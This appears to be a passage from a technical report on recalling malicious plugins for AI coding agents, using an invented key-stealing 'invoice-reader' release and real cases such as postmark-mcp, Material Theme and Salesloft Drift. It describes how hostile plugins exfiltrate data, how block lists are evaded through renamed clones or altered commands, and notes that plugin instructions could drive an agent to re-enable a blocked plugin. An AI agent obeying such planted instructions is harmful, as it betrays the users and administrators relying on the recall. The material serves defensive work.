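An alarm may show that a release exceeds its declared permissions without showing why. The publisher may have written the declaration carelessly, an intruder may have hijacked the publisher's account, or the author may be hostile. The cause determines which releases the operator can still trust and how it should treat the publisher.

When a publisher has declared permissions carelessly, the plugin usually has an innocent use for the undeclared access, such as sending crash reports to a well-known service. The host can refuse that access and leave the rest of the plugin running while the publisher corrects the declaration. WordPress.org, the plugin directory for the website software WordPress, takes a similarly narrow approach to risky updates. Since June 2026, its *Automated Security Review* has held each new release while several AI models and a malware scanner examine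 the changes. If the risk score is too high, WordPress.org withholds that release, emails the findings to the publisher, and keeps offering the previous version.

WordPress.org tells publishers that the score measures "risk, not intent", because an accidental vulnerability can score as high as malware. The distinction is useful for agent plugins too, since a careless publisher can expose users' passwords as thoroughly as a malicious one, and the case can be just as urgent.

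If a plugin has been hijacked, its earlier releases may be sound. Signs of a hijacking include a login from an unfamiliar place just before publication, a recent change of owner, and files in the release that are missing from the public source code. The operator should freeze the publisher's account, since the intruder can use it to alter the publisher's other plugins. The operator should also contact the publisher at an address that was on file before the suspicious login, because an intruder may answer messages sent to the account.

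A hostile author is more likely if the same hidden code appears in several releases, or if other plugins from the same account also steal data. A clean history does not rule out a hostile author, as the skills.sh campaign showed.

In Mozilla's *What does review rejection mean to users?*, the response to a problem with a Firefox extension depends on the cause. Publishers normally receive feedback and a chance to fix the problem, and Mozilla may block the extension if they do not. If the extension is deliberately malicious, Mozilla may block it without notifying the publisher.

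Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for invoice-reader's behavior. Reading invoices does not require SSH keys, and sending the keys to an unlisted server makes a mistake even less likely. The operator cannot yet tell a hijacking from a hostile author, but in the first hour it should respond to either by disabling release 2.3, stopping new installations and freezing the publishing account.

The cause matters more when the operator decides whether to return users to release 2.2. If reviewers have read that release and it downloads no further code or instructions, its behaviour does not depend on whether its author later turned hostile, so the operator can offer it as a temporary replacement even before learning who wrote 2.3. But if the connected service belongs to a hostile author, users should not send that service any more invoices.

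### When to disable before the review is complete

An operator can set a threshold for disabling a suspect release by comparing the expected loss from disabling it now with the expected loss from waiting. Waiting for certainty leaves users exposed, and acting on every suspicion causes needless outages. Let p be the chance that the release is hostile, whether its author or an intruder made it so. Let H be the harm the operator would avoid by disabling a hostile release now instead of at the end of the review, and let C be the loss from the outage if the release is harmless.

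If the operator waits, the expected harm is pH. If it disables the release, the expected cost of a needless outage is (1 − p)C. It should act when

pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(H + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless outage costs each user of invoice-reader $20 in manual work, and disabling a hostile release saves each user $500 in replacing keys and checking servers. The threshold is 20 / 520, or 3.8%. The number of installations does not affect the threshold, because it multiplies both amounts. Across 40,000 installations, a needless outage would cost $800,000, and disabling a hostile release would save $20 million.

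The threshold is low because the harm is 25 times the cost of the outage, and it rises quickly if that ratio shrinks:

| Situation | C | H | Disable if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | $20 | $500 | 3.8% |
| 2.3 has already stolen the keys on nine of ten machines | $20 | $50 | 29% |
| The review takes 14 days instead of one | $280 | $500 | 36% |
| Hosts already refuse reads of the SSH folder, and little other harm is possible | $20 | $10 | 67% |

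The 14-day case assumes that most of the harm comes from the first theft, so a longer review prolongs the outage but adds little to the harm. A registry that reviews quickly can therefore justify disabling plugins on weaker evidence. The last case shows that enforcement also allows more time for review. If every host blocked the theft, the operator could wait until it was fairly sure before disabling the plugin. In practice, it cannot assume that all 40,000 installations have the blocking rule.

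The chance p is the hardest number to estimate. Only 16% of alarms from the hypothetical scanner described earlier were correct, which is still above the 3.8% threshold. But a registry that disabled a plugin on every such alarm would be wrong about five times in six, and users might respond by switching off recalls altogether. C should include the damage this would do to every future recall.

A short review can often show which response to choose. Few users are likely to run invoice-reader during a 15-minute review, and if the reviewer finds the SSH path in its script, p is far above every threshold in the table. If no reviewer is available from Friday until Monday, the registry should decide on Friday using the threshold.

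#### Why removal and accusation need more evidence

The same evidence would not justify removing invoice-reader permanently. Once hosts have disabled it, the operator can finish its review without exposing anyone further, so removing it permanently today instead of next week prevents almost no harm. A mistaken removal also costs more, because no review will end the outage and the publisher may lose its income. If H falls to $1 per installation and C rises to $100, the threshold becomes 99%.

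A public accusation is harder still to justify. At p = 4%, calling the publisher a thief would be wrong in at least 96 of every 100 similar cases. Even if the operator is certain that release 2.3 steals keys, an intruder may have written it, which would make the publisher a victim. Users can protect themselves without knowing the author's motives if the operator tells them what the release does and that the operator has disabled it.

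### Microsoft's removal of Material Theme

Microsoft took all of these steps at once against one VS Code publisher. On February 26, 2025, it removed Material Theme – Free, a colour theme with nearly 4 million installations, from its marketplace and forcibly uninstalled it from users' editors. Two researchers at the security company ExtensionTotal had reported that the theme contained malicious code, according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*.

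Microsoft also banned the developer, Mattia Astorino, and removed all of his extensions, which had more than 13 million installations in total. Explaining the decision on Hacker News, a member of the VS Code team wrote that the outside analysis had found "multiple red flags that indicate malicious intent" and that Microsoft's own researchers had confirmed it (reproduced in Huli, 2025, *vscode material theme is not a malware*).

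The formal reasons were heavily obfuscated (deliberately hard to read) code and unreasonable dependencies, including one for starting other programs. Astorino blamed an outdated dependency from sanity.io. He complained that Microsoft had not contacted him before or after the ban, and said he could have fixed the problem "in 30 seconds". According to SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed due to security red flags*, he also accused Microsoft of destroying ten years of reputation and trust.

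Two weeks later, Microsoft restored his account and extensions. Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, apologised, writing that "we moved fast and we messed up". He said the themes had set off several of Microsoft's malware indicators, and that Microsoft had investigated and reached the wrong conclusion. He promised a clearer policy on obfuscated code and changes to Microsoft's scanners and investigations.

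Temporarily disabling the theme may have been reasonable. Losing a colour scheme matters little to most users, whereas malware in an editor can reach everything the user can, so disabling it would have required little evidence. The ban, the removal of the developer's other extensions and the public claim about intent needed much stronger evidence. None of them was necessary to protect people from the theme while Microsoft checked it.

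By June 2025, Microsoft had described a more careful process in *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025). When a repeat scan or a sandbox test flags an extension, security engineers review it by hand before removing it, to avoid false positives. Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110, so about one review in five did not lead to removal.

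Human review alone might not have saved Material Theme, because Microsoft's researchers had looked at it and agreed with the accusation. Asking Astorino for the readable source code would probably have helped more. Once the registry has disabled a plugin and kept its own copy, the usual concern that a hostile author could destroy evidence is a weak reason not to contact a suspect.

### The certificate that disabled Firefox add-ons

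A host can also disable plugins when nobody has ordered a recall. Firefox loads an add-on only if it can trace the add-on's digital signature to a root certificate inside the browser. In 2019, nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate, which the root had signed. That certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on May 4, as Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains. Firefox could no longer verify those add-ons and began to switch them off.

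Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019) found that, before the certificate expired, Mozilla had generated a replacement and planned to deploy it. The team that signed add-ons believed that Firefox did not check the dates on signing certificates. The team responsible for checking signatures knew that Firefox ignored the dates on each add-on's own certificate, but may not have realised that it still checked those on the intermediate certificate. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) traces part of the confusion to an earlier incident, after which Mozilla had turned off the date check only for add-ons' own certificates. Nobody had tested what Firefox would do after the intermediate certificate expired.

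Firefox rechecked add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the failure spread gradually. Mozilla could therefore protect people whose browsers had not yet checked by quickly sending out a fix that suppressed the recheck. It then worked on restoring the add-ons that Firefox had already disabled.

Mozilla's main repair was a new certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so that existing signatures would still be valid. To issue it, Mozilla needed its root key, which it kept offline in a secure device, and an engineer had to drive to where the device was stored. Mozilla then delivered the certificate inside an add-on, which it had signed with the new certificate so that Firefox would accept it. Delivery began less than nine hours after the team started work, and most users had the repair 6 to 12 hours later.

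Mozilla sent this add-on through a system it normally used for research studies. It did not reach users who had turned off studies or data collection, or users of Firefox for Android. Some people had to turn on data collection to get the repair. Mozilla then deleted the extra data it had collected, and lost some legitimate data with it. Some users also lost add-on data, such as the settings of an add-on that keeps browsing accounts separate.

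When an agent host checks a plugin's signature or downloads a list of recalled plugins, it needs to respond differently to a plugin that the operator has recalled than to one that it cannot verify. If it cannot verify a plugin, the host could refuse new installations but let existing ones run for a few days with a warning. However, an attacker who can block the check could then keep a hostile plugin running for those few days. A host that refuses to run anything it can't verify avoids that risk, but a missed renewal can then cause an outage for everyone.

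Saint-Andre and Miller recommend testing with system clocks set to future dates, which would probably have exposed Firefox's problem. They also recommend separating update delivery from data collection. An agent platform's method for reversing a recall should therefore work even when plugins do not, and should reach users who have declined to share data.

### Who may order a recall, and who may overrule it

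Someone must be able to disable a plugin at any hour. In Copilot Studio, only people with one of three administrator roles can use quarantine. This limits mistakes and abuse, but if none of them is available, the plugin keeps running. Saint-Andre and Miller found that unclear responsibilities and a lack of established emergency contacts had slowed Mozilla's response.

A registry could let any on-call security engineer disable a release temporarily and leave bans and permanent removals to a separate group. The risk of giving more people this power is that an intruder could steal an engineer's account and disable popular plugins. Short time limits and an audit log would reduce the damage but wouldn't prevent it.

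Software can make some of these decisions by itself. WordPress.org blocks a risky release as soon as the automated review finishes. A mistaken block only delays an update, because websites keep their existing version. Disabling a plugin that people already use is more disruptive, so a person should confirm that decision unless the evidence is unusually clear, such as an exact match with known malware.

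#### Second approval

Mozilla's *AMO Blocklist* requires a second administrator to approve a block if the add-on has at least 100,000 average daily users. Below that limit, one administrator's decision is enough. A plugin with invoice-reader's 40,000 installations would fall under the limit.

Requiring a second approval slows down the recalls that protect the most people. The second person may also see the same misleading evidence and agree, as Microsoft's researchers did with Material Theme. A reasonable compromise would let one person disable a widely used plugin for 24 hours, with the block lapsing unless a second person confirms it. A hostile plugin could then start running again because the second person was away, so the system should alert more people as the deadline approaches.

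#### Staged release

An operator can send a recall to a small share of installations first. Disabling invoice-reader on 1% of them would affect 400, and the operator could check whether the recall also broke something else. Microsoft offers a less disruptive option for policies that apply to agent identities, a report-only mode that shows administrators a policy's effect before they enforce it.

While the operator watches those 400 installations, the other 39,600 remain exposed. If a plugin is stealing keys, the operator should keep each stage to minutes or skip staging. Staging makes more sense when the plugin has a vulnerability with no known attacks, or when the recall mechanism itself has changed.

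#### Local override

Firefox has two levels of block. A hard block disables an add-on completely, while a soft block lets the user turn it back on. Soft blocks limit the damage from false alarms, because a user who depends on the add-on can accept the risk. Mozilla can also block individual versions of an add-on.

Users may override a soft block out of habit even when the warning is correct, much as most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Operators should therefore use soft blocks for careless declarations and hard blocks for code that steals data. In a company, the administrator should make this choice for all users. The host also has to prevent the agent from using the override, or a plugin's instructions could cause the agent to re-enable the plugin.

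### Appeal and reinstatement

A publisher needs a way to correct a mistake like Microsoft's. ClawHub has an appeal form for banned accounts, and OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says moderators can lift a hold after confirming a false positive. If a scanner classifies a version as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number.

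An appeal is of little use if nobody looks at the case again. WordPress.org admits that releasing a fixed version is almost always faster than waiting for its staff to consider an appeal. That works for a publisher with a real bug to fix, but it may force one with harmless code to rewrite it just to pass a scan. In May 2026, a publisher asked Open VSX, another registry of editor extensions, for a manual review after its scans had classified his extensions as malware, and denied any intention to cause harm. Kellerman (2026) refused the appeal in a single sentence in *Sincere appeal for manual review and recovery path*. The decision may have been correct, but the reply gave the publisher no way to judge it.

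Mozilla puts appeals in a separate queue and, depending on the violation, assigns them to other moderators, the product team, or its trust and safety or legal staff. A new reviewer is less likely to defend the first decision out of pride.

Appeals also have drawbacks. Hostile publishers can flood the queue, and they can use a detailed explanation of a block to evade the scanner next time. The second risk is smaller for ClawHub, since anyone can already run its scanner themselves. Most registries could at least name the file and the behaviour that caused the block, as WordPress.org does.

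Reinstating a plugin should not automatically restore all of its old permissions. According to OpenClaw's *clawhub moderation*, when ClawHub's administrators lift a ban, they restore the skills it had hidden, but revoked access tokens stay revoked. This protects users if an intruder still has a copy of a token, but it creates extra work for honest publishers and their users. In Gainsight's case, that work included reconnecting apps across many companies.

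If an intruder wrote release 2.3, the operator should block that release permanently and reinstate invoice-reader as release 2.4, with a new digest and a full review. The publisher should first secure its account and replace its publishing tokens. Hosts can then restore each user's settings from quarantine and ask the user to approve the plugin again. Some users will decline or never see the request, and the publisher will lose them even if it did nothing wrong. If the first alarm was false, the operator should lift the block on the original release and restore its permissions without asking users again, because the plugin has not changed.

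## Withdrawing a plugin from the registry and from installed copies

An operator that has decided to recall invoice-reader can withdraw it in four ways, which are easy to confuse because a notice may call any of them "removal". Delisting only takes the plugin out of the registry's catalogue. Blocking new installations and updates makes the registry or the host refuse to fetch the plugin, even for someone who has its exact address. Disabling stops the host from loading an installed copy but leaves its files in place. Deleting removes those files.

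Only disabling or deleting installed copies helps people who already have release 2.3. A host that refuses every update to invoice-reader protects people on release 2.2 from the code that steals keys, but it also prevents people on 2.3 from getting the repaired release 2.4. An operator that blocks updates should therefore disable the installed copies at the same time or exempt release 2.4.

### What deleting postmark-mcp from npm left running

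The postmark-mcp package shows that a registry's catalogue matters little to people who have already installed something from it. An outside developer had published the package on npm as an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to The Stack, Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not yet put its own MCP server on npm.

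The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp were harmless, SC Media reports. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address at giftshop.club, a site the developer owned. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025, and lists password reset links, invoices and internal messages among the mail it exposed. The server needed permission to send email to do its job, so a permission check would probably not have caught the extra recipient.

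Koi Security found the line and wrote to the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. By the early hours of September 26, a public database of malicious packages had an entry for it, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

Deleting the package from npm stopped new installs, but Koi Security pointed out that copies already on people's machines kept sending mail to the developer. Users had to learn of the problem, remove the server themselves, and replace any password or key that had passed through it.

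Nobody knows how many copies kept running. ThaiCERT counts 1,643 downloads before the deletion, while Koi gives a rate of about 1,500 a week. Koi overstates the harm when it says every one of those weekly downloads was still compromised, because downloads include clean versions, repeated installations and automated systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* quotes an estimate of 300 affected organisations, which it explains as 20% of 15,000 users. But 20% of 15,000 is 3,000, and 300 is 20% of 1,500, so the magazine probably added a zero. It also quotes an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, which would be 10 to 50 from each of 300 organisations. Both estimates are based on guesses about usage. npm could not disable the remaining copies, and it could not count them because it receives no report when someone stops using a package.

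The deletion also removed evidence. Koi had saved what it needed beforehand, but a registry should not depend on an outside company to preserve evidence. Before questioning the publisher, the registry should save its own copy of the suspect release and stop the publisher from deleting the release.

### Claude Code

The maintainer of a Claude Code marketplace can delist a plugin by deleting its entry from the catalogue file. This also seems to stop installed copies from loading once a machine has fetched the new catalogue. Anthropic warns that changing a plugin's name in the catalogue "breaks every existing install", and that users of a plugin see a `plugin-not-found` error if its entry is gone.

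A maintainer can also add `"invoice-reader": null` to the catalogue's `renames` section. When someone next starts Claude Code with invoice-reader in their settings, Claude Code removes the entry and shows a notice that the plugin is no longer in the marketplace. Versions before 2.1.193 show the error instead. Claude Code cannot edit an organisation's managed settings, so an administrator has to remove any entry there by hand.

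Anthropic designed `renames` for ordinary renamings and retirements, and it is a weak way to recall a malicious plugin. Users see the same notice whether the publisher abandoned the plugin or the plugin stole SSH keys. Anthropic describes the change to the user's settings but does not say that Claude Code deletes the plugin's files. Only the marketplace's maintainer can add a `renames` entry, so the mechanism does not help if the maintainer is the attacker.

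#### Does Claude Code uninstall delisted plugins?

An unofficial copy of Claude Code's source code from April 2026, posted as *source dump of claude code*, includes automatic uninstallation, but only for marketplaces that set the option `forceRemoveDeletedPlugins`. For those, the program uninstalls any plugin whose name is missing from the catalogue, except plugins that only an administrator installed, and keeps a record of what it uninstalled. Anthropic's guide to installing and managing plugins does not mention automatic uninstallation.

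It is unclear whether Anthropic's official marketplace sets this option, so a delisted plugin may remain on users' machines. The code may also have changed since April.

Even with the option set, the code compares only plugin names, not versions. If the maintainer kept invoice-reader in the catalogue but pointed its entry back to release 2.2, the code would uninstall nothing, and a machine that did not update would keep 2.3. According to a comment in the code, Claude Code once also downloaded a file giving the reasons for removals. Anthropic dropped it because it caused about 29.5 million requests to GitHub a week and supplied only explanatory text.

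#### What an administrator can do

A company's administrators can act without waiting for the marketplace by writing managed settings, which override the settings of individual users and projects.

One of these settings, `blockedMarketplaces`, blocks whole marketplaces. Claude Code checks it when someone adds a marketplace and whenever it installs, updates or refreshes a plugin, including in the background. Anthropic does not say that Claude Code checks the setting when it loads an installed plugin, so an administrator should assume that copies already on disk keep working. Blocking the marketplace that carries invoice-reader would also stop updates to every other plugin in it.

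To block a single plugin, the administrator can set `"invoice-reader@team-tools": false` under `enabledPlugins` in managed settings, where "team-tools" is an invented marketplace. According to Anthropic, this prevents anyone in the organisation from installing the plugin and hides it from the marketplace. Because managed settings take precedence, it should also turn off copies that users have already enabled. Anthropic's description covers only installation and visibility, so the administrator may want to confirm this on a machine that has the plugin.

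The setting has no version field, so it would disable release 2.2 as well as 2.3, and the administrator would have to remember to lift it when 2.4 came out. It also identifies a plugin by its name and marketplace, so the same files installed from another marketplace keep running.

If the plugin includes an MCP server, `deniedMcpServers` stops Claude Code from loading that server wherever it is defined, including inside a plugin or in a file that another administrator deployed. The only exceptions are servers that run inside the application that started the session. An entry can match a server's name, its web address or the exact command that starts it. A command entry is easy to evade, because it no longer matches if someone adds an argument to the command. Blocking the server also leaves the plugin's skills, scripts and hooks in place, so it would not stop release 2.3 if a script carries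 out the theft.

Anthropic has built settings into Claude Code that stop some installed plugins from loading. `disableCommandPluginSources` blocks new plugins that install by running a marketplace-supplied command, and stops existing ones from loading. An administrator can also stop Claude Code from loading plugins kept in a user's or project's skills folder by adding `{ "source": "skills-dir" }` to `blockedMarketplaces`. Neither measure affects plugins installed from a marketplace as ordinary archives.

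#### When a user tries to turn the plugin off

People without an administrator have to disable invoice-reader themselves, and they may not notice if this fails. If a project's shared settings enable the plugin, turning it off in their personal settings has no effect, because the project's settings take precedence. They have to turn it off in the project's local settings file instead. The uninstall command handles this better by letting them choose whether to disable the plugin only for themselves or remove it from the shared settings for everyone.

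Dependencies also make a recalled plugin harder to remove. Suppose a user installed a bookkeeping plugin that depends on invoice-reader, so Claude Code installed both. Anthropic explains that Claude Code won't disable a plugin while another enabled plugin depends on it, and prints a command that disables both. If the user uninstalls the bookkeeping plugin, invoice-reader stays installed until they run a separate clean-up command. A recall notice should therefore tell people to look for the recalled plugin by name, even if they don't remember installing it.

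Removing a whole marketplace is more thorough, because Claude Code then uninstalls every plugin that came from it and clears their settings. This is reasonable if the marketplace itself is malicious, but excessive for removing a single malicious plugin.

#### Plugins that an organisation distributes through claude.ai

Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can also distribute plugins through their claude.ai accounts, which sync them to members' copies of Claude Code. When an owner deletes a plugin, Claude Code removes it from members' copies at the next sync, and an open session drops it after a reload.

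Several details in Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* could interfere with a recall:

- An owner can set a plugin to "Not available" for everyone, but a setting for a particular group replaces the organisation-wide one. If the finance group has its own setting that installs invoice-reader, its members keep the plugin until the owner changes that setting too.
- When someone belongs to two groups, the more permissive setting applies. Anthropic says that groups exist to give teams access to tools and are not meant as a security boundary.
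- If the organisation keeps its plugins in a GitHub or GitLab repository and a sync fails, members keep the last version that synced, which could be release 2.3.
- Members cannot turn off a plugin that the organisation has marked "Required", even if they have read that it steals keys.

Anthropic's page gives two different descriptions of what triggers an automatic sync from GitHub. Under the stricter one, a sync starts only when a merged change raises a plugin's version number, so deleting a plugin might not start one. An owner should therefore start the sync by hand and check that it succeeded. In an emergency, an owner can turn off skills for the whole organisation, which removes every skill and plugin already synced to Claude Code, including invoice-reader.

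In Claude Code, adding a marketplace to the block list stops further installations from it, even if a user registered it earlier. But on claude.ai, marketplaces that were added before the list existed stay until someone removes them.

### Other agent platforms

ClawHub can hide a skill and block downloads of it, but OpenClaw loads the plugin on the user's machine, and the owner must run a command to remove it. OpenClaw's uninstall command clears a plugin's settings and installation record but deliberately leaves one line, `enabled: false`. According to OpenClaw, this is because the program repairs itself at startup and might otherwise reinstall a package that another setting still refers to. Reinstalling the plugin does not re-enable it. Any host that restores missing components needs a similar marker, because without one a restart may undo the recall.

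OpenAI has two kinds of plugin. An app in ChatGPT runs on its developer's servers and receives requests from ChatGPT, so OpenAI can stop it for everyone by no longer sending those requests. A plugin for the coding agent Codex can put skills and local MCP servers on the user's machine. Removing such a plugin from OpenAI's directory prevents new installations from there, but an existing copy stops only if Codex or the user turns it off. The user can do this by setting `enabled = false` in the plugin's entry in Codex's configuration file.

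Administrators of GitHub Copilot can require or block particular plugins in a managed settings file. GitHub says that Copilot checks these settings when a user signs in, and that users must first upgrade to a supported version. Cursor, which makes a code editor, warns that it may delist plugins whose publishers leave security problems unfixed, but delisting alone protects only future users.

The official MCP Registry has the least direct control because it stores only descriptions of servers, while their code stays on npm, PyPI (the main registry for Python packages) or another service. Each version has a status of active, deprecated or deleted. Marking a version "deleted" hides it from ordinary listings but keeps the record available to other software, so that catalogues that copied the entry can also remove it. A host disables an installed copy only if its developers have written it to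 check the status and act on it. If the MCP Registry had listed postmark-mcp, changing its status would not have removed the package from npm or stopped installed copies from sending blind copies of emails.

### Editors, browsers and PyPI

Microsoft's VS Code goes furthest in withdrawing plugins. When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from the marketplace and adds it to a list that the editor downloads and uses to uninstall it. This protects people who don't read security news, but it also means mistakes do more harm, as happened when Microsoft forcibly removed Material Theme from millions of editors.

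Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's extension registry, supplies many editors built on VS Code's open-source code. In October 2025, attackers used leaked publishing tokens to put malicious extensions there in a campaign called GlassWorm. The registry removed the extensions and revoked the tokens. The Eclipse Foundation considered the incident "fully contained and closed" as of October 21 (*Open VSX security update, October 2025*, 2025).

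That claim was about the registry, and the foundation does not describe any action on copies already installed. Several companies make the editors that use Open VSX, so each would have to disable the extensions in its own product. The malware was designed to steal developers' credentials. The foundation also argued that the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of victims because bots and the attackers themselves had inflated the count. This is plausible, but the foundation gives no estimate of its own.

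Chrome and Firefox generally disable installed extensions rather than delete them. Chrome disables an extension that Google has identified as malware. If Google removed the extension from its store for a lesser violation, or the developer withdrew it, Chrome warns the user but lets it run. Mozilla's hard and soft blocks make a similar distinction, and Mozilla could use either to block release 2.3 of an extension without affecting release 2.2.

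Unlike most agent hosts, the standard version of Firefox accepts only add-ons that Mozilla has signed, even if the developer distributes them from a private website. Mozilla can therefore block an add-on by its identifier wherever the user got it. Claude Code doesn't require plugins to be signed, so a plugin can reach a user without Anthropic having a record of it.

Since 2024, PyPI administrators have been able to "quarantine" a suspect project so that nobody can install it and its owner cannot change or delete it. The administrators keep access to the files and later either delete or restore the project. This kind of quarantine would have prevented the developer of postmark-mcp from erasing the package. It suits early suspicion because a project that turns out to be harmless is simple to restore. PyPI's quarantine acts only on the registry, so it does not affect packages that people have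 already installed.

| Platform | Delist | Block new installations and updates | Disable installed copies | Delete installed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Marketplace's maintainer | Administrator, by marketplace or plugin | Administrator, by plugin; a missing catalogue entry also seems to stop loading | User; automatic only if the marketplace sets an option |
| Organisation's plugins on claude.ai | Owner | Owner, subject to group settings | Member, unless the plugin is required | Owner, through the next sync |
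| ClawHub and OpenClaw | ClawHub | ClawHub, for its own downloads | User | User |
| ChatGPT apps | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can stop sending requests | No local copy |
| Codex plugins | OpenAI, in its directory | OpenAI, in its directory | User | User |
| GitHub Copilot | Marketplace's maintainer | Administrator | Administrator | User |
| MCP Registry | Status "deleted" | No; the code is elsewhere | No | No |
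| VS Code | Microsoft | Microsoft | Deletes instead | Automatic for malicious extensions |
| Open VSX | Eclipse Foundation | Eclipse Foundation | Left to each editor | Left to each editor |
| Chrome | Google | Google | Automatic for malware | User |
| Firefox | Mozilla | Mozilla | Automatic; users can override a soft block | User |
| PyPI | Quarantine | Quarantine | No | User |

Agent platforms depend more on administrators than browsers do. A company with managed settings can disable invoice-reader on all its machines, while an individual using the same host may have to notice the problem and disable the plugin themselves. The platforms could narrow this difference by having the host itself apply a list of disabled releases, as VS Code and Firefox do.

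### Cutting off a connector

A connector has no files on the user's machine, so the platform can disable it without reaching 40,000 separate copies, but it has to cut the right connection. If invoice-reader were a connector, the host would send requests to the plugin maker's server, and that server would use its own access token to fetch invoices from the user's accounting service.

An administrator who adds the connector to `deniedMcpServers` stops Claude Code from contacting the maker's server, but the maker still has the token and can keep reading the user's invoices without an agent. Removing the connector from the agent platform's directory does not end that access either. To end it, the accounting service must revoke the token, or the user must disconnect the app in the service's settings.

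The platform's review of connectors before listing is no substitute for being able to withdraw them. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, Anthropic does not manage MCP servers or audit their security.

Services commonly issue an app two tokens: an access token that works for a short time, often an hour, and a refresh token that lets the app obtain new access tokens for weeks or months. A service has to revoke the refresh token as well as the current access token, or the app can request another. Some services check only an access token's signature and expiry date, so the token may keep working until it expires, even after the service revokes it.

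#### Salesloft Drift

Drift was a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It passed information from these chats to Salesforce and other services, using tokens it held for the companies' accounts. In August 2025, attackers stole those tokens. Salesforce treated the attackers' requests as coming from an app the company had approved, so they did not need to break into Salesforce or trick any of the companies.

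Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that the thefts from Salesforce took place between August 8 and August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. This single action cut off an app used by hundreds of organisations, most of which probably did not yet know they had a problem. Recalling locally installed plugins could not be as simple.

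The revocation still came two days after the last theft that Google dated. The thieves kept the records they had exported and searched them for passwords and for keys to other services such as Amazon's cloud. Support requests are a good place to look because customers paste configuration files and credentials into them. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in its stolen records and replaced them all. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these credentials, because other services had issued them.

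It also covered only part of what Drift could reach. On August 28, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for other Drift connections. On August 9, they had used some of these to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen. An operator recalling a connector should therefore first list every service it connects to, then ask each one to revoke the connector's tokens. Usually only the maker has the full list, which is a problem if the maker is hostile.

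### Copies outside the registry

A plugin can also reach users through places that its registry does not control. Some companies run mirrors, which keep local copies of packages so that work can continue when npm is unavailable. A mirror that stored postmark-mcp 1.0.16 before the deletion could keep supplying it. Anyone can also copy a public git repository to another account, and deleting the original does not remove those copies. A container image with a plugin built in keeps its copy too, because that copy does not update.

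Block lists work poorly against these copies because they block by source. If an administrator blocks one GitHub repository as a marketplace, Claude Code will still accept a copy of it under another owner. An entry can use an asterisk to cover everything one owner publishes, but only from version 2.1.223. Earlier versions read the asterisk literally and blocked nothing, so a company running a mix of versions could be protected on only some of its machines.

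An allow list works better, because a copy is forbidden until someone approves it. Claude Code's allow list, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, limits where people can install plugins from. In June 2026, GitHub released a public preview of a setting with the same name for Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code (GitHub, 2026).

Renamed clones get past rules that identify a plugin by name. The postmark-mcp package impersonated a genuine project. Anthropic's tools for plugin authors reject names that could pass for Anthropic's own, but a hostile publisher can avoid those tools. Anthropic notes that Claude Code still installs and loads plugins with such names.

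Republishing release 2.3 as "invoice-helper" would change the digest of the whole archive, but the script that steals the keys might be identical, so an operator should also search for the digests of individual files. Changing one character in the script would defeat that search too. Unless the copier wants the keys sent somewhere else, the address of the server that receives them is harder to change, because changing it would lose the stolen data.

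Publishers often offer the same plugin in several registries, and withdrawing it from one does not remove it from the others. The Eclipse Foundation says that it shares intelligence with the operators of other extension marketplaces. Operators of agent registries need to do the same, because the one that discovers the theft may run only one of the registries that offer invoice-reader.

Manual installation avoids registries. Anthropic suggests sending colleagues a plugin's folder or a zip file when only a few people need the plugin. Since May 2026, Claude Code has also been able to load a plugin from a web address for one session, which Anthropic recommends for trying a plugin before adding it to a marketplace. On claude.ai, an organisation's allow and block lists do not apply to plugin files that members upload.

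Administrators can close most of these routes. Managed settings can reject the options that load a plugin for one session, and can stop Claude Code from loading skills, hooks and MCP servers that users or projects supply themselves. On claude.ai, an owner can turn off skills that users create. With these restrictions, employees can no longer write a small skill for their own work without asking for approval, and some may turn to an agent that the company does not manage. A company that handles sensitive data might keep the restrictions permanently. Others could prepare the settings in advance and apply them only during a recall.

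When nobody can find the remaining copies, the operator can block what they need to do harm. If a company blocks connections to the server that receives the SSH keys, the original release 2.3 cannot send keys there, whatever the plugin's name or source, as long as the machine's traffic passes through the company's network. To stop the variant that sends keys through api.ledger.example, the company would also have to block that declared address, which would stop every copy of invoice-reader from working, including the repaired one.

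## Issuing a signed advisory

The operator can directly disable invoice-reader only on hosts it controls. Other hosts need an advisory, which is a published, machine-readable notice. For a host to act on an advisory safely without waiting for a person, the advisory must identify the affected copies exactly, and the host must be able to check who issued it and whether it is current.

### What an advisory must contain

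A registry can publish all its advisories in one list, so that a host has a single file to fetch. This invented list has one entry, for release 2.3:

```json
{
  "sequence": 1842,
  "issued": "2026-12-04T15:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T15:00:00Z",
  "advisories": [
    {
      "id": "EXREG-2026-0117",
      "registry": "registry.example",
      "plugin": "invoice-reader",
      "affected": { "introduced": "2.3" },
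      "sha256": {
        "archive": "(digest of the release archive)",
        "scripts/read-invoices": "(digest of the script)"
      },
      "observed": [
        { "action": "file.read", "resource": "{home}/.ssh/**" },
        { "action": "https.post", "resource": "collect.example:443" }
      ],
      "severity": "critical",
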